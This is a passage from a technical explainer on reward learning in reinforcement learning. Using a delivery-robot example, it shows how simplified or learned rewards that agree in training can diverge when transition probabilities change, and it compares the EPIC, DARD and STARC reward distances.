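The most tempting of these rewrites replaces the rewards for several outcomes with their average. The robot's short path gives 10 at the customer and −10 in the ditch, which averages 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 = 9.6, so an engineer might write "short: 9.6" and drop the distinction. But that average is only correct at the training value of p, 0.98. The rewritten reward stays at 9.6 when p changes, so the robot always takes the short path. Under the original reward, the long path is worth 9, while the short path is worth 6 at p = 0.8 and 0 at p = 0.5, so the robot loses an average of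 3 points per run at p = 0.8 and 9 at p = 0.5.

Many other pairs of numbers would do equally well in training. If the robot gets x at the customer and y in the ditch, any pair with 0.98x + 0.02y = 9.6 gives the short path its correct value. At another p the path is worth px + (1 − p)y, so the gap x − y determines how strongly the value responds to a change in p. The gap is 20 in the original reward and 0 in the flat one. With x = 0 and y = 480 the gap is negative, so the path's value rises as the ditch becomes more likely. At p = 0.99 the path appears to be worth only 4.8, and the robot avoids it even though it has become safer. At p = 0.9 it appears to be worth 48. The fault in the flat reward is harder to spot, because 9.6 looks reasonable and anyone reading the other reward would notice the 480.

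In practice, engineers often have to estimate the transition probabilities as well. If they record 100 trips on the short path, there is a 13% chance that none ends in the ditch, and the average would then be 10. Skalse and Abate prove a related result for reward learning (Theorem 73). If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong transition law for the expert's environment, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be close to the true one under any transition law, including the expert's own.

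### Dropping a term that rarely matters

Deleting the ditch penalty raises the short path's value in training from 9.6 to 9.8, so it isn't next-state averaging, which would leave that value unchanged. The robot's choice in training stays the same because the short path was already better and the deletion only increases its lead. But as shown earlier, the deletion moves the robot's switching point from p = 0.95 to p = 0.90, and between those values the two rewards lead to different paths.

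The damage from deleting the penalty depends on its size, which is hard to infer from the robot's behaviour in training. If the penalty is c points, the short path is better under the original reward as long as p is above (9 + c)/(10 + c). At p = 0.98, this holds for every c below 40. With c = 39, the switch point is 0.9796, so p only has to fall by less than a thousandth for the two rewards to favour different paths. The delivery-only reward still switches at 0.90, regardless of the penalty. Just above 0.90, a robot following the delivery-only reward loses almost 3.9 points per run if the deleted penalty was 39, compared with about 1 point for the original penalty of 10.

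An engineer could compensate for the deletion by lowering the reward for a delivery by the short path to 9.6/0.98, or about 9.796. The rewrite is then an exact case of next-state averaging and gives the correct value of 9.6 in training. However, the switch point moves only to about 0.919, so the two rewards still favour different paths when p is between 0.919 and 0.95. Comparing the ranges of p over which each reward favours the short path would reveal this difference, but comparing their values at p = 0.98 would not.

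An automatic simplifier is also most likely to drop rare terms. Suppose it fits a simpler reward to recorded steps by minimising the average squared error. Replacing the ditch penalty of −10 with 0 adds 0.02 × 100 = 2 to that average on the short path. Getting every delivery wrong by 1.5 points would add about 2.2, so dropping the ditch penalty entirely counts as the smaller error.

### Transitions that never happened in training

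Masking means letting the reward take any value on a chosen set of transitions. Masking transitions that never happened in training allows a shorter description of the reward, because the description can ignore them. Whether this is safe, even in training, depends on why they never happened.

Masking a transition that has probability zero under the transition law is a special case of next-state averaging, because the average multiplies that transition's reward by zero. Suppose the robot trained at p = 1 and never saw the ditch. An engineer can then set the ditch reward to 0, which gives the delivery-only reward, or to 10, which lets the reward be written as "short: 10". The short path is worth 10 in training either way. Once the ditch becomes possible, the robot switches paths at p = 0.90 under the first reward but always takes the short path under the second.

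The original learned reward for a ditch that never appeared in training may also be unreliable, because it depends on the algorithm's inductive biases. But it may still be a good guess, and masking discards it.

Other transitions are possible, but no run from the training start reaches them. If every training run began at the waypoint W, the robot would go straight to the customer and never pass through the depot. The rewards for both paths out of the depot could then be anything. If the start moved to the depot, those rewards would affect the robot's behaviour, even though the transition law hadn't changed. Changing the starting states is harmless only if the original and simplified rewards have the same optimal actions in every state, and masking unreachable transitions doesn't ensure that.

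Rewards can be changed much less freely for transitions that the robot could reach but chooses not to. A robot on the short path never visits W, yet the reward for going from W to the customer must stay below 9.6/0.9, or about 10.67. Above that, the long path becomes better and the policy changes even in training. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about demonstrations by an optimal expert. The rewards in unvisited states can vary a great deal, but the rewards for steps that lead there may have to compensate so that going there doesn't become optimal.

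### Rewards that store the old policy

If an engineer only wants to keep the optimal policies in one environment, the full set of permitted rewrites is what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. A reward r₂ qualifies if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

Σ T(s' | s, a) [ r₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under the original reward. Since every state has at least one optimal action, Ψ satisfies the Bellman equation for r₂, and that equation has only one solution. So Ψ is the new optimal value function. Skalse and Abate describe the procedure as picking an arbitrary new value function and then adjusting the reward to fit it, while keeping the same actions optimal.

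The simplest choice is Ψ = 0. The expected reward must then be zero for every optimal action and negative for every other action. The optimal advantage A⋆ from training has this form, with 0 for the short path and −0.6 for the long one. An even simpler reward, which gives −1 for taking the long path and 0 for everything else, also has this form. It is very easy to read, but it contains only an instruction not to take the long path.

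A reward r(s, a) of this kind makes the old policy optimal under every transition law. The reward is never positive, and the old policy collects zero in every state, so no other policy can do better. Re-optimising the reward after the environment changes therefore returns the old policy, however badly that policy now performs. This happened in the earlier example of A⋆ at p = 0.90, where the robot kept to the short path and lost a point.

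These rewrites can also change the order of the non-optimal policies. Skalse and Abate show that, in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some pairs of rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

A learned reward can depend on old policies even before it is simplified. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) study adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The classifier's output is the agent's reward, so the agent learns to behave in ways the classifier mistakes for the expert's. They argue that, as the agent improves, the classifier loses the ability to recognise the poor policies from early in training. By the end, they argue, it gives useful rewards only to policies close to the final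 one and may mislead a new agent that starts from random behaviour. They therefore keep classifiers from earlier stages of training and use the whole collection as the reward.

### Keeping only the order of the rewards

Some rewrites keep the order of individual rewards but not the distances between them. Skalse and colleagues define a zero-preserving monotone transformation as one that keeps rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero. Clipping is a common, similar rewrite that replaces every reward beyond a limit with the limit itself, but it can make different rewards equal.

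The order of rewards is enough to decide between two single rewards that are certain to arrive. When outcomes are random, the sizes of the rewards also matter, because the agent has to weigh a likely gain against an unlikely loss. Suppose an engineer caps the robot's rewards at 5, so a delivery gives 5 instead of 10 and the ditch still gives −10. In training, the short path is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 10 = 4.7 and the long path 4.5, so the robot behaves as before. But it now switches paths at p = 0.967 instead of 0.95, because the ditch has become twice as bad relative to a delivery. Limiting the penalty to −5 and leaving deliveries at 10 moves the switch point the other way, to 0.933. Applying both limits halves every reward, which is positive scaling and therefore safe.

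Monotone transformations of the reward aren't reliably safe even in training. Changing the ditch penalty from −10 to −50 preserves the order of the rewards, but it lowers the short path's expected return to 8.8 at p = 0.98, so the robot takes the long path instead.

Learning from comparisons can introduce the same distortion. If people always pick the stretch of behaviour with the higher return, their answers reveal only the order of the returns. How much this order reveals about the sizes of the rewards depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an environment with a single action, where the agent collects one positive reward and then nothing. Replacing that reward with any other positive number produces the same answers. In another of their examples, the agent can choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1 + γ. Taking the larger reward once is worth the same as taking the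 smaller one twice, and this tie fixes the ratio between them. Noisy comparisons are more informative if the noise follows the exponential rule introduced earlier, because people then make more mistakes when two returns are close.

### Shaping folded into state-action rewards

Potential shaping is safe under every transition law because the term γΦ(s') refers to the state the agent actually reaches. A reward of the form r(s, a) has no access to that state. An engineer who wants shaping in this form has to replace Φ(s') with its average under the training law, which gives the added term

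γ Σ T(s' | s, a) Φ(s') − Φ(s).

This combines shaping with next-state averaging. In training, the policies keep their order. Under a new transition law the terms no longer cancel, and the value of taking action a contains an error of

γ Σ [T_training(s' | s, a) − T_new(s' | s, a)] Φ(s'),

plus any such errors from later steps.

For example, let Φ(X) = −20 in the ditch and zero everywhere else. Ordinary shaping would subtract 18 when the robot lands in the ditch and add 20 when the truck tows it out one step later. These amounts cancel after discounting. The folded version subtracts 0.9 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.36 every time the robot chooses the short path, and still adds 20 for every tow. At p = 0.98, the tow adds a discounted 0.36 on average, so the short path is still worth 9.6.

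At p = 0.8 the robot lands in the ditch ten times as often as in training. The tow should now subtract 3.6 on average, but this reward still subtracts only 0.36, so the short path's value comes out as 9.24 instead of 6. Because 9.24 is above the long path's 9.0, the robot takes the short path and loses 3 points. It doesn't switch to the long path until p falls to 0.68, and just above that the loss is about 5.4 points.

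Luo and colleagues describe the same failure in deterministic environments, where the average is the next state predicted by the training dynamics. They point out that nobody has to add the shaping deliberately, because a network that receives only the state and action can learn to predict the next state internally and build the shaping term from the prediction. Their method tries to prevent this by passing the state and action through separate encoders, trained so that the result contains as little information as possible about the next state. On four simulated control tasks with changed dynamics, agents trained on the resulting rewards achieved higher returns than agents trained with other adversarial methods. The approach suits tasks whose true reward doesn't depend on the outcome of an action. It doesn't suit the delivery robot, because removing information about the next state would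 also remove the reason to avoid the ditch.

### How far two equivalent rewards can diverge

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any reward r₁, training law, deployment law and function L(s, a). It shows that some reward r₂ differs from r₁ only by next-state averaging under the training law, yet has an expected reward of exactly L(s, a) under the deployment law for every state and action where the two laws differ. For those states and actions, the expected reward in training therefore puts no constraint on the expected reward in deployment.

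The proof needs only two linear equations for each state and action. For the robot's short path, suppose p falls to 0.97 and someone wants the path to be worth nothing there. The equations are

0.98x + 0.02y = 9.6 and 0.97x + 0.03y = 0,

and the solution is x = 28.8 and y = −931.2. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because each sums to 1, so equations of this kind always have a solution.

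Skalse and Abate show that if data can't distinguish rewards related by next-state averaging, it can't guarantee the right optimal policies under any other transition law (Theorem 52). This result applies to demonstrations under all three usual assumptions about the expert. In Theorem 53, they measure the possible error with the same distance between rewards that they use in Theorem 55 for changes in the discount factor. Within any group of rewards that the data can't distinguish, the largest distance under the new law is again 1, the maximum, even though the two laws may be almost the same and may differ in only one state.

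Skalse and Abate explain this with a slippery gridworld. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a square grid whose edges wrap around. In training the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work the same way. In deployment the floor is dry and every move goes straight. The example has two rewards that depend only on the direction the agent actually moves, and they are equivalent in training but opposites in deployment.

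| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Trying to go left earns an average of −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0. Every policy therefore has the same value under both rewards, and someone watching an expert on this floor can't tell which reward the expert has. But on the dry floor, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

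The second reward in this pair favours going right as long as the agent slips more than a third of the time, so the chance of slipping can fall quite far from its training value of two thirds before the two rewards disagree. For a small change to do the same harm, the reward values must be larger. If the second reward gives −199 for moving straight right and 101 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left, trying to go right still earns an average of 1 in training. But if the chance of slipping falls from 0.667 to 0.66, the average becomes 0.34 × (−199) + 0.66 × 101 = −1, and the two rewards are opposites.

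### Are these only worst cases?

Skalse and Abate argue, as they do for the discount factor, that every true reward, however ordinary, has counterparts that fit the training data equally well but lead to very different behaviour under the new transition law. So the theorems aren't limited to unusual cases, even though few people would expect a learned reward to contain −199 and 101 in this arrangement. Knowing more about the true reward doesn't remove the problem as long as the learning algorithm may return any reward that fits.

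No rule for choosing among rewards that fit the data can guarantee that a learning algorithm avoids the strange counterparts for every possible true reward. Skalse and Abate consider an algorithm that always picks the same reward for the same data. If two true rewards produce the same data but have different optimal policies in deployment, the algorithm returns one answer for both and must be wrong about at least one. Picking a reward in the middle of each group of rewards that produce the same data can at most halve the worst error. Since the largest distance within a group is 1, an error of about 0.5 remains possible, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

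The reply works if the guarantee must hold for all possible true rewards. It is weaker if only plausible rewards matter, because a rule that is right about the ordinary reward and wrong about the 199-point one is then the better choice.

Someone simplifying a reward has both the original and simplified functions, so they can check how much the two differ on each outcome. The flat reward of 9.6 differs from the original by −0.4 at the customer and +19.6 in the ditch. These differences are 20 points apart, so each fall of 0.01 in p adds 0.2 points of error to the short path's value. They couldn't calculate this from the training values alone, which are identical for both rewards. In practice, Theorem 4.2 means that even an exact match between Q-functions, advantages or policies in training is no evidence that they will match elsewhere.

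### Restricting the class of rewards

The theorems assume that the true reward and the learned reward can be any function of the state, the action and the next state. Skalse and Abate examine what happens if both must belong to a smaller class of functions.

One option is to allow only state-action rewards r(s, a). No two different rewards in this class are related by next-state averaging, because none of them depends on the next state, so Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply. However, the true reward must also be in the class. The robot's isn't, because its reward for the short path depends on where it lands, and r(s, a) can at best assign that step 9.6 regardless of where the robot lands.

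An engineer can sometimes bring a reward into the class by adding states or steps. Suppose the robot spends one more step at the customer handing over the parcel. A reward of 10/0.9, or about 11.1, for being at the customer and −11.1 for being in the ditch then gives the short path a value of 20p − 10 and the long path 9.0, the same as under the original reward for every p. Skalse and colleagues regard such conversions as a formality when someone is designing a task. They are more of a problem when the reward is learned from data, because the records may not include the extra states.

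Folded shaping remains possible even when the true reward is in the class of state-action rewards. The two changes in the ditch example, −0.36 for choosing the short path and +20 for the tow, depend only on the state and the action. Adding them to any state-action reward gives another state-action reward with the same policy order in training but, in general, a different one at p = 0.8. Skalse and Abate note this possibility. Next-state averaging alone is impossible within the class, and by their account shaping alone is too if the potential varies between states, but combining the two allows any potential. Skalse and colleagues add that every shaping term fits into r(s, a) in a deterministic environment, because the state and action determine the next state. Restricting rewards to this class therefore removes the most extreme ambiguity but doesn't make a learned reward transferable.

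Sparse rewards, which are zero for most transitions, are another candidate. As the previous section mentioned, rewards for a single transition never differ by shaping, which avoids the trouble with discount factors. Sparsity helps less when transition probabilities change. For example, one reward might give 9.796 for a delivery by the short path and 10 for one by the long path, while another gives 480 for landing in the ditch and 10 for a delivery by the long path. Each has only two nonzero entries, and both make the short path worth 9.6 in training. At p = 0.99 the first reward favours the short path and the second favours the long one, but at p = 0.9 these preferences are reversed.

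Skalse and Abate also sketch a probabilistic version. Suppose the true reward is likely to have low complexity and the algorithm looks for a low-complexity reward that fits the data. The learned reward is then probably close to the true one, provided the data can distinguish between low-complexity rewards that differ in ways that matter. They leave open which complexity measures meet this condition.

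An algorithm that prefers simpler rewards would fail for the robot. It would choose the delivery-only reward, which leaves out the ditch, because that reward is simpler than the true one and explains the same demonstrations at p = 0.98. Demonstrations at a second value of p, such as 0.92, would rule out the delivery-only reward, because the expert would take the long path at that value.

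## Producing the simpler reward and measuring how far it has moved

An algorithm that looks for the simplest reward consistent with the robot's behaviour in training may drop the ditch from the reward. Jenner and Gleave avoid this by first choosing which rewrites to allow, then searching only among those. They call this reward preprocessing, because it comes before anyone plots or inspects the reward. An engineer who allows riskier rewrites also needs to know how much the reward has changed. Several groups have proposed distances between reward functions, mostly for comparing a learned reward with the true one. The same distances can be used to compare a learned reward with its simplified version.

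### Searching for the most readable equivalent reward

The first step is to choose which rewards count as equivalent to the learned one. Jenner and Gleave allow only potential shaping, so every candidate ranks all policies in the same order as the learned reward under every transition law. They leave out positive scaling because their plots can show rewards of any size. Allowing it would also let the search lower almost any measure of complexity by dividing every reward by a million, which wouldn't make the reward easier to read.

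The second step is to choose a cost that is low for readable rewards. One option is sparsity, which is low when most rewards are close to zero:

J_sparse(r) = E[ f(r(s, a, s')) ].

The other is smoothness, which is low when the reward changes little from one step to the next:

J_smooth(r) = E[ f(r(s₀, a₀, s₁) − r(s₁, a₁, s₂)) ].

Both averages are over a chosen distribution of steps, and f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). Counting the non-zero rewards would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient descent can't minimise a count, and noise keeps most learned rewards from being exactly zero anywhere. Since a reward can be readable for different reasons, Jenner and Gleave suggest running the search with several cost functions and showing the reader all the results.

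The third step is to search for a simplified reward of the form r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is a table with one number per state or a small neural network. Gradient descent adjusts Φ to lower the cost function. The algorithm only has to evaluate the learned reward, so it works regardless of that reward's internal structure or origin. With a table and f(x) = |x|, the cost function is convex in the potentials, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. This isn't guaranteed with the logarithm or a neural network. In the last step, a person inspects the result, for example as a heat map or a curve over time.

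Suppose the delivery robot has learned the confusing reward from earlier, which gives 10.8 for reaching the waypoint and −2 for going on to the customer. The absolute values of the rewards for the robot's five possible steps add up to 32.8. The total for the original reward is 30, but the search can get down to 20 with the sparsest equivalent reward, which gives 1 for a delivery by the short path, −19 for the ditch and 0 for each step of the long path. This is easier to read than the original because its values are relative to the long path. The short path gains 1 point if it works and loses 19 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking when p is above 19/20, or 0.95.

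The smoothness cost leads to a different reward. The cost is zero when the reward is about 4.74 for each step of the long path, −5.26 for each of the two steps through the ditch and 10 for a direct delivery. This spreads the reward evenly over each route, and the robot still switches paths at p = 0.95.

The distribution of sampled steps affects how readable the simplified reward is, but not whether the robot chooses correctly. If the sample contains only trips on the short path, the sparsest reward gives 0 for a delivery on that path and −20 for the ditch. No sampled step involves the waypoint, so its potential keeps the value it had at the start of the search. The reward for the long path may therefore look odd, but the robot's choice is still correct at every p. With a simpler model fitted to the same sample, a correct choice at every p is not guaranteed.

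### What the experiments recovered

Jenner and Gleave first tested whether the search can undo shaping they had added to two rewards in a 10 × 10 gridworld. "Goal" gives 1 in the top right square and 0 everywhere else, and "Path" favours a diagonal route to the goal. They added shaping to each reward using three potentials: the distance to the goal, the same distance with its sign reversed, and random numbers. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original every time, even for Path, which isn't sparse. The choice between |x| and the logarithm made very little difference.

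Results were worse for rewards learned from data. The authors trained reward models in the same gridworlds on synthetic data, using either preference comparisons or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which takes its reward from a classifier. Preprocessing tended to make the goal stand out a little more in the preference-based rewards, but they still looked very noisy. The adversarial rewards differed even more from the true reward, and no potential could remove the difference.

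The third test used mountain car, a standard control task in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The task has infinitely many possible steps, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over five expert runs instead of for every step. They trained one model on preferences derived from the true reward, and another on preferences derived from the true reward shaped with the optimal value function, to imitate people who reward partial progress. Preprocessing made both models much simpler, especially the second, though noise remained in both. Sparsity worked better than smoothness.

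If a learned reward were just a shaped copy of a simple true reward, the right potential would turn it back into the simple one. The leftover noise therefore means either that the search missed the right potential or that the learned reward isn't such a copy. To tell these apart, Jenner and Gleave ran the search on shaped versions of the true mountain car reward. It recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant, for two simple potentials, and simplified the reward considerably for a more complex one. They conclude that the noise in the learned rewards is probably an accurate picture of errors in those rewards. This is reasonable, although the result for the more complex potential leaves some possibility that imperfect search contributed to the noise.

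An error that shaping can't remove may not change the optimal policy. Small errors may be harmless at every p the robot will meet, as the 0.2 bonus at the waypoint was above p = 0.96. Because of the noise, the learned reward needs testing against the deployment law, and the plots show where to look.

### A larger class gives a simpler reward and a weaker guarantee

Jenner and Gleave suggest that a larger class might remove more of the noise, but they warn that the simplified reward might then have different optimal policies in some environments. In the robot example, adding next-state averaging at p = 0.98 to the class reduces the smallest possible total of absolute rewards from 20 to 0.6. The reward that achieves this total gives −0.6 for choosing the long path and zero for everything else. This reward is A⋆ from training, which stores the old policy. Optimising for sparsity leads to A⋆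 because what to do can often be described more briefly than what matters.

Jenner and Gleave left classes between these extremes for later work. *Calculus on MDPs* showed that knowing which transitions are possible usually isn't enough to define such a class. Limits on the transition probabilities can be enough, but the search would then need a constraint that checks each candidate against those limits.

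*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites preprocessing as an example of removing shaping before evaluating a reward, because shaping can distort the evaluation. Distances between rewards rely on the same idea. They replace each reward with a canonical form, a fixed representative of its class, so that equivalent rewards become identical. This representative can be any member of the class as long as the choice is consistent, whereas preprocessing looks for the most readable one.

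### EPIC: one distance for all transition laws

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first of these distances, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its canonical form is

C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[ γ r(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γ r(S, A, S') ],

where S and S' are independent random states from one distribution and A is a random action. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term. The average reward for leaving s' contains −Φ(s'), and the average reward for leaving s contains −Φ(s), so the two middle terms cancel the addition. The last term cancels the constants that are left over.

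EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a "coverage distribution" of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so EPIC needs no separate normalisation step.

The formula contains no transition probabilities and pairs every state with every other, including pairs that are impossible in training, because they may become possible in deployment. In one of Gleave and colleagues' gridworlds, the reward "Path" penalises leaving a route, and "Cliff" has a drop worth −4 beside the route. Both have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but if the agent can slip, the optimal policy for Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to keep away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two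 rewards is 0.27, a difference that would not have shown up in a comparison of trained policies on the non-slippery grid.

When a reward depends only on the next state, its canonical form is the reward minus a constant, so the EPIC distance can be computed directly from the correlation between the two rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to evaluate rewards from an image model. It also works for the robot if every arrival at the customer gives 10 and every arrival in the ditch gives −10. If the coverage distribution comes from training runs in which the robot picks its path at random, the delivery-only reward has an EPIC distance of 0.08 from the original, because the robot seldom lands in the ditch and the penalty there has little effect on the correlation. If all four places are equally likely as next states,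 the distance is 0.30.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose this weakness. It matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. In their maze task, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on steps from random exploration and almost zero on steps from an expert. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored about −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward. With a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.397. Gleave and colleagues recommend measuring the distance on a distribution that broadly covers the plausible steps. For a simplified reward, that means including the states whose rewards the simplification changed.

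EPIC comes with a bound on loss. If π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards r_A and r_B, the return under r_A lost by following π_B is at most

16 K ‖r_A‖₂ D_EPIC(r_A, r_B) / (1 − γ),

where ‖r_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward. The number K must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of each step is at least the probability that either policy takes that step at any given time. The transition law enters only through K, so the bound also covers environments that nobody has tested. With uniform coverage, K is never more than the number of states squared times the number of actions.

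The bound guarantees that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to guarantee a small loss in practice. With four states, two actions and γ = 0.9, uniform coverage allows a K of 32, and the bound multiplies the distance by 5,120 times the size of the reward. Even a distance of 0.01 would then allow a loss of 51 times the size of the reward.

The distance was more useful as a predictor. In the maze task, Gleave and colleagues compared four learned rewards with the true one and trained policies on each, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances in this table use coverage from random exploration.

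| Learned from | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, state only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, state and action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Training on the true reward gave returns of −5.2 and −6.6. The distance separated the two good rewards from the two bad ones in both mazes, though four rewards in one task are limited evidence. The policies that the adversarial method trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of about −5. Only policies trained from scratch on those rewards failed. This fits Luo and colleagues' argument that such rewards are informative only near the final policy.

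EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality, so if someone simplifies a reward in stages, the distance between the original and final rewards is at most the sum of the distances for each stage. Gleave and colleagues suggest that inspecting one reward could provide some assurance about others close to it.

### DARD: leaving out impossible steps

Asking a learned reward about impossible steps can produce meaningless numbers. A network that has only seen a home robot roll across the floor may return anything for a step in which the robot teleports across the room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws next states from a model of the transition law:

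C_T(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[ γ r(s', A, S″) − r(s, A, S') − γ r(S', A, S″) ].

Here S' is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s'. The potentials cancel as they do in EPIC, and the last stage again computes a correlation. The transitions in the formula are all possible except perhaps the one in the last term, which goes from S' to S″ even though S″ may not be able to follow S'.

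Wulfe and colleagues tested the EPIC and DARD distances on a task with bouncing balls and on a robot arm. One of their rewards was a shaped copy of the true reward on possible steps and pure noise on impossible ones. In the balls task, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 but its DARD distance was 0, and policies trained on it did as well as policies trained on the shaped reward without noise. On the robot arm, a reward learned from preferences led to an average return of 33, and a reward learned from labels led to 82. The preference reward was still slightly closer to the true reward by EPIC distance (0.165 against 0.182). By DARD distance the label reward was closer (0.050 against 0.064), which matches the order of the returns.

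EPIC's large distance for the noisy reward is appropriate if steps that are now impossible could become possible in deployment, since masking them is safe only while they remain impossible. Wulfe and colleagues state that DARD assumes similar dynamics in training and deployment, which they consider reasonable for many physical systems. A robot will not start teleporting, but its environment may gain new walls, and the icy path may become more slippery. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. This can happen with a smooth reward and very short time steps.

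### STARC: a distance tied to one transition law

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, took the dependence on the transition law further. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances whose canonical forms remove next-state averaging as well as shaping. One such form, called Value-Adjusted Levelling or VAL, fixes a policy π and calculates

c(r)(s, a, s') = Σ T(s' | s, a) [ r(s, a, s') + γ V^π(s') ] − V^π(s),

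where the sum runs over next states. This is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the advantage of action a under π. For a robot that picks its path at random, the canonical reward at p = 0.98 is +0.3 for the short path and −0.3 for the long one. Like A⋆, it contains the training probabilities, so it is suitable for measuring a distance but not for reuse as a simplified reward.

The next stage divides each canonical reward by its size, so that multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not affect the result. The last stage measures the distance between the two scaled rewards. Several measures of size and distance are valid. Skalse and Abate use a standard version in which the distance ranges from 0 to 1. It measures both size and distance with Euclidean length, and uses the canonical form that makes this length smallest.

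A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order under the chosen law. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove an upper bound for the other cases. If r₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(r₁, r₂),

where J₁ is the score under r₁ and the constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, for some pair of policies. A large distance therefore implies that some change of policy that r₂ approves of would be costly under r₁. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

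Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can provide a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, since all policies earn the same return where actions have no effect. STARC is consistent with this because it measures the distance separately for each environment. If actions have no effect, every canonical reward is zero and so is every distance.

The upper bound covers all pairs of policies, so it is more informative than a comparison of optimal ones. For example, the earlier rewrite gives 9.5 for quitting instead of 0, with quitting possible only at the depot. The short path remains optimal in training, but quitting now ranks above the long path, so the STARC distance is 0.81 (using VAL with a random policy and the same lengths as the standard version). An engineer who only wants to preserve the optimal policies might prefer a measure from *Robustness in the Face of Partial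 Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) that is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies under a given law.

### The case against the earlier distances

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that EPIC does not bound the loss relative to the range of returns. They prove that in every environment, some pairs of rewards have the largest possible relative loss but an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero. To construct such a pair, they add the same large term to two opposite rewards, choosing the term so that it averages to zero under the transition law.

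For the robot, such a term could be +20 for reaching the customer by the short path and −980 for the ditch, which average to zero at p = 0.98. Adding it to the original reward leaves the short path best, and adding it to the negated original leaves the long path best. But the large numbers dominate both rewards, so their canonical forms are highly correlated, and larger numbers would bring the EPIC distance even closer to zero. EPIC's bound still holds because it is proportional to the size of the reward, which is now huge compared with the 0.6-point difference between the paths.

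This objection is serious for anyone who will use the reward at p = 0.98, but less so for someone preparing for a change in the environment, because the two rewards disagree only when p is between about 0.9794 and 0.9806. The added term makes the long path better under both rewards below that range, and the short path better under both above it. In this example, a small EPIC distance is misleading at the training value of p but fairly describes the two rewards at nearly every other value.

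EPIC can also be too strict. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues use a version of the earlier example in which the amounts for a single action's outcomes are swapped between two rewards. The two rewards rank all policies identically under every transition law, but the EPIC distance between them is above zero.

The criticisms of DARD are more basic. Its transformation adds a term that depends on s and s' together, which shaping can't do, so the transformed reward may not rank policies in the same order as the original. Applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues prove no bound on loss. DARD can also depend on impossible steps, which it was designed to avoid. In the counterexample, an agent moves around a cycle of three states whatever action it takes, and two rewards are zero on every possible step but differ on impossible ones. Every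 policy is equally good under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

The three distances differ as follows.

| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition law | none | one, from a model | one, chosen by the user |
| Canonical form removes | shaping | shaping | shaping and next-state averaging |
| Comparison | correlation | correlation | distance after dividing by size |
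| Upper bound on loss | relative to the size of the reward | none proved | relative to the range of returns |
| Lower bound on loss | no | no | yes |

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also compared the distances on random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. Measuring size and distance by sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a poor combination of measures lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. STARC did clearly better in this test, but the test used the same transition law for the distance and the loss, so it doesn't show how well a distance measured in training predicts loss after the law has changed.

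### From 0 to 1 when the law changes

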